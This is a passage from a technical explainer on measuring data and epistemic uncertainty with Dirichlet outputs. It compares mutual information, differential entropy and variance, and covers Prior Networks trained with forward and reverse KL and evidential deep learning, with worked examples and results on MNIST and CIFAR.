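| The tractor, flat | (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 | 1.00 |
| The tractor, corner-heavy | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.440 | 0.658 | −4.16 | 4.55 |

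Mutual information distinguishes the blurred animal from the tractor, which total uncertainty and maximum probability cannot do. It is 27 times higher for the tractor's flat Dirichlet than for the blurred animal's, which is sharp and in the centre. It is also low for the clear cat, so it rises with a lack of evidence and hardly changes with ambiguity.

Differential entropy also separates the blurred animal from the flat tractor, but it depends on data uncertainty too, as Malinin and Gales acknowledge. The clear cat and the blurred animal have differential entropies of −7.25 and −3.45, even though their precision is the same.

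Mutual information and differential entropy rank the two Dirichlets for the tractor in opposite orders. The corner-heavy Dirichlet has higher mutual information than the flat one but lower differential entropy, lower even than the Dirichlet for the blurred animal. Differential entropy measures only how spread out the density is, and a density can be as concentrated near the corners as around a peak in the middle. Mutual information is high when seeing one label would reveal a lot about π, and under the corner-heavy Dirichlet one label nearly determines π. The choice of measure therefore determines which Dirichlet should represent an unfamiliar input, and the training target has to match. If a network learns to give unfamiliar inputs corner-heavy Dirichlets, a detector that uses differential entropy would rate its predictions on them as confident.

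Hüllermeier and Waegeman object to differential entropy on the same grounds, since two distributions can have equal entropy but reflect quite different states of information. For example, if q is the probability of the positive label in a two-class problem, the density 12(q − ½)² is concentrated near 0 and 1. Swapping the halves of this density on either side of q = ½ concentrates it around ½ instead, which leaves the differential entropy unchanged but reduces the variance to one sixth.

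Vacuity agrees with mutual information here, but a value of 4.55 makes no sense as a share of belief. The definition requires every parameter to be at least 1.

### The objections of Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues set out what a measure of uncertainty for second-order distributions should do, and then tested the entropy-based measures against the list:

- No measure is ever negative.
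- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the probability sits on a single π.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform distribution.
- Spreading a distribution out without moving its mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version demands that it raise them.
- Moving a distribution towards the centre without changing its shape never lowers data or total uncertainty.
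- Moving it anywhere without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

Total uncertainty fails the strict rule on spreading because it is the entropy of the mean. With two classes, for example, it is the same for the uniform distribution over q as for the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, since both have mean 1/2.

But no measure can satisfy the whole list. Suppose we draw q from the uniform distribution, then replace it with 1 with probability q and with 0 otherwise. The average for each q is still q, so this spreads the uniform distribution out into the two-point distribution. The spreading rule therefore requires the two-point distribution to have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the uniform one, while the rule about the uniform distribution requires it to have no more. The two must tie, and the strict version of the spreading rule doesn't allow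 even that. If the uniform distribution is to have the most epistemic uncertainty, spreading must sometimes lower uncertainty, as it does with differential entropy.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* that mutual information obeys the spreading rule. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from π to the mean, which is convex in π. By Jensen's inequality, spreading a distribution while keeping its mean never lowers the average of a convex function. Wimmer and colleagues also claimed that mutual information violates the rule, but the supposed counterexample compares a two-point distribution on 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform distribution. Their means are 0.7 and 0.5, so neither is a spread of the other that keeps the mean.

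The objection that mutual information changes when a distribution is moved is sound, but the effect is small. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.039 bits. Shifting the interval to run from 0.45 to 0.85 raises it to 0.043 bits, although the learner knows π just as precisely. The paper gives 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure is too high. The increase is also awkward because one might expect uncertainty to fall as the distribution moves away from the centre.

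The estimate of data uncertainty is an average over what the learner believes, so vague beliefs give a vague estimate. After five training examples, the Dirichlet for the clear photograph of a fox is (1, 1, 6), which has a total uncertainty of 0.736. Of this, 0.630 counts as data uncertainty and only 0.105 as mutual information, even though the picture is not ambiguous. For the tractor, about three quarters of the total uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. For a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes, the share is 94%.

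Wimmer and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They used ensembles of ten networks and a Bayesian method called the Laplace approximation on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. The noise in the images did not change, so the estimate of data uncertainty should have risen towards its true value. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, it started high and fell. The experiment also shows that the problem does not depend on Dirichlets.

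From this they conclude that data and epistemic uncertainty should not be added to get total uncertainty. A learner who knows nothing should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If the two measures share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero data uncertainty, which is wrong whenever the labels are noisy. They argue that the difference is at best a lower bound on data uncertainty.

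Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) defend the sum in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* by interpreting each term as a loss. Under the flat Dirichlet, the best prediction of the tractor's label gives each class a probability of one third, and its expected logarithmic loss is 1.099. Learning π first lowers the expected loss to 0.833. The difference, 0.265, is the expected benefit of learning π, so the terms add up by construction. However, "data uncertainty" then means the loss that the learner expects to remain after learning π, which need not be close to the ambiguity of the photograph.

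### Variance, distance and classes

In the paper that corrected the claim about spreading, Sale and colleagues propose to replace entropy with variance. They treat each class as a yes-or-no question, where Y_c is 1 if the label is c and 0 otherwise, and split the variance of the answer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi_c(1-\pi_c)]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_c)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

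Summing over the classes gives one number for each kind. For a Dirichlet the sums are simple:

$$\text{total} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} m_c(1-m_c), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\text{total}}{\alpha_0+1}$$

The epistemic part is 0.0004 for the clear cat, 0.006 for the blurred animal, 0.167 for the flat tractor and 0.402 for the corner-heavy one, which is the same order as mutual information gives. Variance does not change when a distribution moves without changing shape, so the objection about shifted intervals does not apply to it. It still isn't highest for the uniform distribution, which with two classes has a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.25 for the two-point distribution.

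Another paper called *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) defines each kind of uncertainty as the distance from the predicted distribution to the nearest distribution that lacks it. Epistemic uncertainty is absent when all the probability sits on one π, so it is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average distance the probability must move to gather at a single point. With two classes, this distance is 0.25 for the uniform distribution, where the best gathering point is ½, and 0.5 for the two-point distribution.

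So the distance is also largest at the corners, and this paper makes that a requirement. If every remaining candidate for π is a corner, epistemic uncertainty should be highest when all corners are equally likely. Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier also co-wrote the earlier paper by Wimmer and colleagues, which required the opposite, and the new paper notes the disagreement. It keeps the uniform distribution as the maximum only for total uncertainty.

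Per-class measures show which classes the network is unsure about, which a single number can't do. Sale and Hofman's label-wise paper gives the example of a tumour scan on which an ensemble had almost no epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then pay experts to label more scans of those two diseases rather than of melanoma.

Raw variance has a weakness as a per-class score. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that the variance of π_c can never exceed m_c(1 − m_c). If the mean probability of a rare disease is 0.01, the variance stays below 0.01 however strongly the networks disagree about it. They divide by the mean instead:

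$$C_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_c)}{2\,m_c}$$

The formula comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of entropy around the mean, where the curvature for class c is −1/m_c. The scores sum to approximately the mutual information. The approximation is poor when the distribution of π_c is skewed, so a skewness check flags such cases.

They tested the score on 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes. A Bayesian network passed each image 30 times, and a score decided which images to hand to a doctor. What counted was how many severe cases among the remaining images the network had graded as mild. Using C_c for the severe grades cut this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Part of the gain over mutual information probably comes from telling the score which grades matter, since a single number has no place for that information.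 Toure and Stephens also conclude that how well the network approximates the Bayesian posterior affects the results at least as much as the choice of measure. (They list obedience to the spreading rule as an advantage over mutual information, but mutual information obeys it too.)

For a single Dirichlet, the per-class scores add no information beyond the mean and precision, since substituting the Dirichlet variance gives C_c = (1 − m_c)/(2(α₀ + 1)). Their sum, (K − 1)/(2(α₀ + 1)), is a convenient estimate of mutual information. For the flat and corner-heavy tractors, the estimates are 0.250 and 0.602, close to the exact values of 0.265 and 0.658.

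### When only the order matters

Much of this dispute has little effect on everyday use. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) observe in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the usual applications need only relative values. A detector of unfamiliar inputs works if unfamiliar photographs score higher than familiar ones, and a system that picks photographs for labelling only has to identify the most uncertain ones. Negative values and totals that don't equal the sum of their parts therefore do no harm in these applications.

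The reply works when the measures agree on the order, as they often do. Among Dirichlets with the same mean, lower precision always gives higher mutual information, variance and vacuity. On real images, Sale and Hofman's detection scores for variance and mutual information differed by at most 1.3 points in four comparisons.

Differential entropy can rank inputs differently from mutual information, even when every parameter is at least 1. Suppose a cat photograph gets (20, 1, 1), which has evidence worth 19 labels, and the blurred animal gets (34, 34, 34), which has evidence worth 99. Mutual information is 0.038 for the cat and 0.010 for the blurred animal, so the cat counts as less familiar. Differential entropy is −4.19 for the cat and −3.45 for the blurred animal, so the blurred animal counts as less familiar. When Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to images of digits, the AUROC for separating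 them from handwritten characters from other alphabets was 99.8 with differential entropy and 22.3 with mutual information, so mutual information mostly ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Jürgens and colleagues list methods that use mutual information, methods that use the precision α₀, and one that uses differential entropy. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a paper on calibrating epistemic uncertainty, uses variance. The Python package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) includes measures based on entropy, variance and distance.

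Order is also not enough to tell a user which kind of uncertainty dominates. The tractor's flat Dirichlet has an expected data uncertainty of 0.833 and a mutual information of 0.265. Comparing these values directly would wrongly suggest that data uncertainty dominates and that a sharper photograph would help. A separate threshold for mutual information avoids this mistake, because 0.265 is high compared with the 0.010 for the blurred animal.

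## How can a network be trained to give these shapes using examples of unfamiliar inputs?

A Prior Network learns to produce these shapes from the labelled training set and a second set of inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as photographs of furniture for an animal classifier. Malinin and Gales assign a target Dirichlet distribution to every input in both sets and train the network to match these targets.

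### The training procedure

Each training step works as follows.

1. The network computes one logit z_c per class, and the exponential function turns each logit into a concentration parameter, α_c = e^{z_c}.
2. If the input comes from the training set and has label y, the target is a sharp peak in corner y. Its parameters are 1 + ν for class y and 1 for every other class. The developer chooses the number ν, the target strength.
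3. If the input comes from the unfamiliar set, the target is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1.
4. The loss measures the distance between target and output, and gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce it.

With ν = 99, a photograph labelled "cat" has the target (100, 1, 1). The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[D(\text{corner target},\, \text{output})\big] + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[D(\text{flat target},\, \text{output})\big]$$

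where γ sets the weight of the unfamiliar inputs and D is a KL divergence. Between two Dirichlets with parameters a and b, this has a closed formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(a)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(b)\big) = \ln\frac{\Gamma(a_0)}{\Gamma(b_0)} + \sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln\frac{\Gamma(b_c)}{\Gamma(a_c)} + \sum_{c=1}^{K}(a_c-b_c)\big(\psi(a_c)-\psi(a_0)\big)$$

In 2018, Malinin and Gales specified the corner target by its mean and its precision. They set the precision to 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, and they smoothed the mean by moving a little probability from the correct class to the wrong ones. Without that smoothing, the target would be an infinitely narrow spike, which is hard to learn by gradient descent.

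The procedure has no target for an ambiguous input, because nobody labels a photograph "ambiguous". The training set contains many blurred animals, split about equally among the three labels. Training on each label moves the output towards that label's corner. The network can't distinguish these photographs, so it has to give them all the same Dirichlet, and training favours the one with the lowest average loss. Whether that Dirichlet has a sharp peak in the centre depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence.

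### Forward KL and the three corners

The 2018 loss is KL(target ‖ output), the forward KL divergence. Suppose a share p_j of the labels for some kind of input is class j, and let β^(j) be the target that goes with that label. Malinin and Gales showed in 2019 that averaging this loss over the labels amounts to averaging the target densities:

$$\sum_j p_j\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(j)})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(j)})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\Big) + \text{constant}$$

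The constant does not depend on the output α. For the blurred animal, the averaged target has three equal peaks, one in each corner, and almost nothing in the centre.

Forward KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of target density to output density at points drawn from the target, so the loss is very large if the output has almost no density where the target has most of it. For example, the central Dirichlet (34, 34, 34) has a density of about 10⁻⁸³ at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), a typical point for the "cat" target.

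The best output follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. It must give each ln π_c the same average as the mixture does:

$$\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0) = \sum_j p_j\big(\psi(\beta^{(j)}_c)-\psi(\beta^{(j)}_0)\big)$$

With ν = 99, the average of ln π_cat is −0.02 under the "cat" target and −5.20 under each of the other two, so its average under the mixture is −3.47. The classes are symmetric, so all three parameters equal a, where ψ(a) − ψ(3a) = −3.47, which gives a = 0.22.

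So forward KL trains the network to output (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) for a blurred animal, with a precision of 0.66, although every target had a precision of 102. Ambiguous photographs of familiar animals therefore get the corner-heavy shape that Nandy and colleagues recommend for tractors, while the tractors get the flat shape.

Even much milder conflict between labels does damage. If 98% of the labels are "cat" and 1% each are "dog" and "fox", the same equations give Dirichlet parameters of roughly (5.0, 0.30, 0.30). The precision is 5.6, and the predicted probability of "cat" is 0.89 when it should be 0.98. If half the labels are "cat", half are "dog" and none are "fox", the parameters are about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), which gives "fox" a probability of 0.23.

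Malinin and Gales criticize forward KL only for training on single labels. It is a sensible loss if the developer knows the correct Dirichlet for every input or has samples from it.

### What the first Prior Networks achieved

The 2018 experiments predate this analysis. On the toy data with three Gaussian clouds, differential entropy separated the region where the classes overlap from the region far from all the data, which entropy could not do. Differential entropy was low throughout the region of the training data and high outside it, whether or not the classes overlapped. This does not show that the network had learned the central peak, because the corner-heavy Dirichlet also has a lower differential entropy than the flat one.

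For images, Malinin and Gales trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them on unfamiliar images from OMNIGLOT (handwritten characters from other alphabets), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), and LSUN (photographs of scenes). The table gives the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar images. The plain network is an ordinary softmax classifier, and the last three columns show different measures from the same Prior Network.

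| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Plain network, entropy | Prior Network, entropy | Prior Network, mutual information | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| MNIST | OMNIGLOT | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| MNIST with heavy noise | OMNIGLOT | 58.4 | 51.8 | 22.3 | 99.8 |

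Against SVHN, the Prior Network scored 98.5 and the plain network 90.8. The entropy of the Prior Network's mean prediction, which ignores the precision, scored 98.2, so most of the gap is not due to the Dirichlet. The Prior Network trained on CIFAR-100 as its unfamiliar set, whereas the plain network never saw an unfamiliar image. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the extra measures add little here, and attribute this to the low data uncertainty of MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose classes are easy to tell apart.

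A network can also get good detection scores by using the wrong features. In a further test, Malinin and Gales treated SEMEION, another collection of handwritten digits, as unfamiliar to the MNIST network. SEMEION differs from MNIST mainly in that its digits fill the image to the edge. The Prior Network detected them with an AUROC of 99.7, compared with 92.9 for the plain network, but a user would probably want a digit reader to read these digits.

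### Why mutual information ranked the noisy digits in reverse

The test in the last row of the table should have favoured the Dirichlet most. Malinin and Gales added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the images, whose pixel values ran from −1 to 1, during both training and testing. The digits became very hard to read, so data uncertainty was high on familiar inputs too. The score for differential entropy barely changed, but the score for mutual information fell far below 50, the score for random guessing. Even Monte Carlo dropout, which needs no unfamiliar examples, scored 79.1 with its own mutual information.

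The 2018 paper reports this result without explaining the reversal. The worked example suggests a cause, although this is an inference, since the paper does not show the Dirichlets for the noisy digits. If noise made the labels conflict, forward KL would have pushed the familiar digits towards the corner-heavy shape, while the unfamiliar characters had the flat target. For three classes, the measures then compare as follows:

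| | Noisy familiar digit, (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | Unfamiliar character, (1, 1, 1) | Expected AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 1.099 | 1.099 | about 50 | 51.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.658 | 0.265 | well below 50 | 22.3 |
| Differential entropy | −4.16 | −0.69 | near 100 | 99.8 |

All three columns of the original result fit this explanation. A sharp central peak on the noisy digits would also explain the entropy and the differential entropy, but mutual information would then have scored high. The order is the same with MNIST's ten classes. When the target precision is 1,000, the wrong classes have parameters of 1, and the labels are spread evenly over all ten classes, forward KL leads to a mutual information of 1.21, compared with 0.37 for the flat Dirichlet.

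The 99.8 is a valid detection score, but it probably doesn't mean that the network had learned the three intended shapes. The network had learned to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it gave ambiguous inputs the wrong shape. Differential entropy was the measure that this mistake did not affect.

### Reverse KL and the centre

The 2019 loss swaps the two distributions and uses KL(output ‖ target), the reverse KL divergence. Averaging over the labels now gives

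$$\sum_j p_j\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(j)})\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\bar\beta)\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar\beta_c = \sum_j p_j\,\beta^{(j)}_c = 1+\nu\, p_c$$

The targets are now on the right, where the formula uses the logarithm of their density. Apart from a constant, the log density of a Dirichlet is a sum of terms (β_c − 1) ln π_c, which is linear in the parameters. Averaging the log densities therefore gives a single Dirichlet with the averaged parameters. For the blurred animal, each parameter is (100 + 1 + 1)/3 = 34, so the loss is lowest at exactly (34, 34, 34).

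Reverse KL averages over points drawn from the output distribution, so it penalises density wherever any one target has extremely low density. In the "cat" corner, the "dog" and "fox" targets both have almost no density. In the centre, all three densities are low, but none is as low as those two are in the corner.

The two losses can be compared by averaging each over one "cat", one "dog" and one "fox" label for the same blurred animal, with ν = 99:

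| Output of the network | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp in the cat corner, (100, 1, 1) | 341.7 | 341.7 |
| Sharp in the centre, (34, 34, 34) | 237.7 | 104.0 |
| Flat, (1, 1, 1) | 6.6 | 140.0 |
| Corner-heavy, (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 3.1 | 338.5 |

Under forward KL, the central peak has 77 times the loss of the corner-heavy shape. Under reverse KL, the central peak has the lowest loss, 104. No output can reduce the reverse KL loss to zero, because the labels disagree.

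The formula 1 + νp_c also works for the milder conflicts. When 98% of the labels are "cat", reverse KL gives the parameters (98.02, 1.99, 1.99). When half are "cat" and half are "dog", it gives (50.5, 50.5, 1), and "fox" has a probability of 0.01. The precision is always ν + K, here 102, so the developer's choice of ν determines how certain the network is about π, whatever the sample size.

The same averaging applies where the familiar and unfamiliar sets overlap. Suppose a certain kind of photograph is equally common in both sets and is labeled "cat" in the familiar one. If γ = 1, the best output is (50.5, 1, 1), halfway between the targets (100, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). If γ = 10, the flat target counts ten times as much, and the best output is (10, 1, 1). The output changes gradually across the border between the sets, and γ determines where it becomes flat.

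### The 2019 experiments

Malinin and Gales reused the toy data with overlapping classes, this time placing the unfamiliar training points in a thin shell around the clouds. The network trained with forward KL had equally high total uncertainty along the class boundaries, in the overlap and outside the data. Its expected data uncertainty was the same throughout the familiar region, so it did not show where the classes overlapped. Mutual information was higher on the class boundaries than outside the data, the same reversal as with the noisy digits, which supports the explanation based on corner-heavy shapes. With reverse KL, data uncertainty was highest in the overlap, and mutual information was low inside the data and high outside.

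Differential entropy was low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones with both losses. But under reverse KL it also rose with class overlap, and the paper concludes that it then behaves more like a measure of total uncertainty. Changing the loss may therefore require changing the detection score.

The second set of results concerns ordinary classification. The table gives the percentage of test images that each kind of network got wrong, averaged over five training runs except for the ensemble, which combines the five plain networks.

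| Dataset | Classes | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.4 | no result | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 41.7 | no result | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Forward KL nearly doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10, while reverse KL slightly reduced it. The 2019 paper gives no forward KL result for the two datasets with more classes, and describes such training as difficult. The 2018 Prior Network had an error rate of only 8.5% on CIFAR-10 with forward KL, but Malinin and Gales had added the ordinary cross-entropy loss to its training, which they did not do in 2019. The added loss probably compensated for the weakness of forward KL.

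The theory explains part of this loss of accuracy. In the equation for the best forward KL output, α_c always rises with p_c, the share of labels for class c, so the most frequent label still gets the highest probability. A network that reached the optimum exactly would therefore choose the same classes as a good softmax classifier. But the probabilities are much closer together, and a small amount of label conflict changes the target drastically. This presumably makes the function harder to learn, though the paper doesn't test this.

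On CIFAR-10, reverse KL was also better than forward KL at detecting unfamiliar images by mutual information. The AUROC rose from 97.8 to 98.2 against SVHN, from 91.6 to 95.7 against LSUN and from 92.4 to 95.7 against TinyImageNet. The ensemble scored 89.5, 93.2 and 90.3 on the same three datasets, beating forward KL only on LSUN.

The CIFAR-100 network, which used TinyImageNet as its unfamiliar training set, scored 100.0 against LSUN and 84.8 against SVHN, both better than the ensemble. Against CIFAR-10 it scored 57.8, close to guessing, while the ensemble scored 76.5 without training on any unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's limited accuracy and to the unfamiliar training data, not to the loss.

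### Which unfamiliar inputs should the developer choose?

That result illustrates the main objection to Prior Networks, which is that the developer has to choose the unfamiliar set without knowing what the network will encounter in use. Malinin and Gales conceded in 2018 that the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown and that samples from it are unavailable. Ulmer and colleagues object that suitable data may not exist, and that even if it does, training on it can't guarantee that the network will recognise other kinds of unfamiliar input, of which there are infinitely many. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) still raises both points.

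As with an ordinary classifier, the loss constrains a Prior Network only on the inputs in its training sets. Adding photographs of furniture with a flat target trains the network to give a flat Dirichlet for furniture. Its output for a tractor still depends on how it generalises, though the developer can hope that it will resemble the output for furniture and not the output for animals.

One way is to generate artificial inputs just outside the training data. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales fitted a factor analysis model, a simple statistical model that describes each image by 50 hidden numbers. They then increased the variance of those numbers so that the generated images would fall near the edge of the familiar region. If the network learns to be uncertain all around that edge, it may stay uncertain further out. In the toy experiments, the data lie in a plane, so a ring of points can surround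 them. But a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and no practical number of examples can surround the data in that many dimensions.

Later methods use more powerful generators. Ulmer and colleagues list one that trains a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images by competing against a detector of fakes, and another that uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and generates new ones from the compressed form. Both methods require training an additional model but don't need a second dataset. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls it a key challenge to generate outliers that are diverse and clearly distinct from the familiar data.

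The other option is to use a real dataset as the unfamiliar examples. For CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of different objects, and for SVHN they used CIFAR-10. Nandy and colleagues also used real datasets, arguing that they are more practical and work better than artificial examples. The dataset must be close enough to the familiar data for the network to learn a useful boundary, but it must not contain the familiar classes. If it does, the flat and sharp targets conflict on the same images, as in the (10, 1, 1) example, and the network becomes uncertain about familiar inputs.

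Research on outlier exposure gives an idea of how much the choice of unfamiliar examples matters. This method trains a plain softmax classifier on the same two sets, with a uniform categorical distribution as the target for unfamiliar inputs. It therefore depends on the unfamiliar set as a Prior Network does, though it doesn't output a Dirichlet distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two copies of an image network trained on CIFAR-10, one of which also trained on unfamiliar images from a subset of TinyImageNet. The exposure improved detection on most of the unfamiliar collections, but not on MNIST, which looks very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes photographed or altered in unfamiliar ways. This loss of accuracy matters because a network that is uncertain about every change in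 conditions would hand over many inputs that it could have classified.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how narrowly the learning can transfer. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unfamiliar" class. It then put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the unfamiliar class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. That failure is more worrying because unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class are the most likely to get a confident wrong label. A Prior Network has no extra class, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but its flat target also has to generalise from the examples it gets.

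In autonomous driving, developers can guess some unfamiliar objects in advance, and they paste pictures of them into street scenes during training. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that methods differ widely in the unfamiliar examples they use and that little research examines how the choice affects results. These differences also make published comparisons hard to interpret, because a better score may come from better examples rather than a better method.

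The original Prior Networks compare less favourably with other methods when those methods train on the same unfamiliar images. Nandy and colleagues compared outlier exposure with the reverse KL Prior Network in this way. For CIFAR-10 networks, the two scored within one point of each other on all three test collections. For CIFAR-100 networks tested against TinyImageNet, outlier exposure scored 89.5 using only the maximum probability, and the Prior Network scored 83.8 using mutual information. On these tests, the Dirichlet did not improve detection beyond what training on unfamiliar examples achieved without it. Its advantage has to come from separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which a softmax output can't do.

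*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, credits Prior Networks with cleanly separating data and distributional uncertainty. The derivation for reverse KL supports this for inputs like those in the two training sets, but the separation can fail badly on other inputs, as the result of 57.8 against CIFAR-10 shows. The review contrasts Prior Networks with Posterior Networks, which need no unfamiliar training examples and instead estimate how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

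## Can a network learn these shapes without examples of unfamiliar inputs?

Developers without a suitable set of unfamiliar inputs can still train a network to output a Dirichlet. Evidential deep learning uses a loss computed only on familiar inputs. Density-based methods estimate how much training data lies near each input. Distillation trains one network to imitate the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

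### Evidential deep learning

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) starts from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence. Subjective logic, a formalism based on this theory, converts belief divided between the classes and "don't know" into a Dirichlet distribution. With ten classes, a belief of 0.8 in one class leaves 0.2 for "don't know", which is called the vacuity. The precision is then 10/0.2 = 50 and the evidence is 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the Dirichlet is (41, 1, …, 1).

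The network only has to supply the evidence. It computes one logit per class, and a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns each logit into evidence e_c. The Dirichlet parameter is α_c = e_c + 1, so an input with no evidence gets the flat Dirichlet. For a training example with label y, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c=1}^{K}\left[(y_c-m_c)^2 + \frac{m_c(1-m_c)}{\alpha_0+1}\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

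where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sum is the expected squared distance between π and the label. For a photograph labelled "cat", it is 0.833 at the flat Dirichlet, 0.064 at (10, 1, 1) and 0.001 at (100, 1, 1), so more evidence for the correct class always lowers it. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced excessive belief and less stable results.

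The last term is the penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards the flat distribution. The vector α̃ is a copy of α with the correct class reset to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. If the network outputs (10, 5, 1) for the cat, α̃ is (1, 5, 1) and the KL divergence is 1.24. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data. If the full penalty applied from the start, the network might settle on the flat Dirichlet for photographs it could later have learned to classify.

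This penalty also pushes the evidence for ambiguous inputs toward zero. Suppose the labels of the blurred animal divide equally among the three classes. Compared with the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1), the sharp central Dirichlet (34, 34, 34) reduces the squared-error part of the loss from 0.833 to 0.673. But each label makes the evidence for the other two classes count as wrong, which adds a penalty of 3.9. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest at about (1.08, 1.08, 1.08), which has a vacuity of 0.93. The network should therefore give the blurred animal almost the same flat shape that it is supposed to give the tractor. This is partly deliberate, because Sensoy and colleagues wanted evidence to shrink to zero for any example that the network can't classify correctly. But it removes the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs.

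Every term in the loss is a sum over training examples, so nothing in it constrains the output for an unfamiliar input such as a tractor. The method relies on the network drawing its evidence from learned patterns that unfamiliar inputs lack. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circle as evidence for the digit zero, but the letter O contains the same circle, so a network trained on digits could find evidence for zero in it.

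Extrapolation is also a problem, because the evidence for a class can grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction. For example, a network with a single input number x, trained on values between 0 and 1, might compute its evidence for "cat" as max(0, 10x). The evidence never exceeds 10 in training but reaches 1,000 at x = 100. Networks with ReLU units can behave this way because they consist of linear pieces like this one.

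The original experiments were still encouraging. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 with high probability between 60 and 100 degrees, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other five, where the evidential network gave higher entropy than the Bayesian methods and ensembles they compared it with. However, they measured the entropy of the mean probabilities for every method, so the result doesn't show whether the precision adds information beyond the mean.

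### When zero evidence stops the learning

The flat starting point also makes training harder. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) show in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that a training example with zero evidence for every class has a zero gradient, whatever its label. If all the logits are negative, ReLU outputs zero evidence for every class, and a small change in the logits leaves the evidence at zero. The penalty on wrong evidence can push an example's logits into this region but can't move them out.

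The problem appeared in a small network trained on only four handwritten digits, without the penalty. Its accuracy rose to 50% and stayed there because two of the digits had landed in the zero-evidence region. On CIFAR-100, an evidential network with ReLU reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network.

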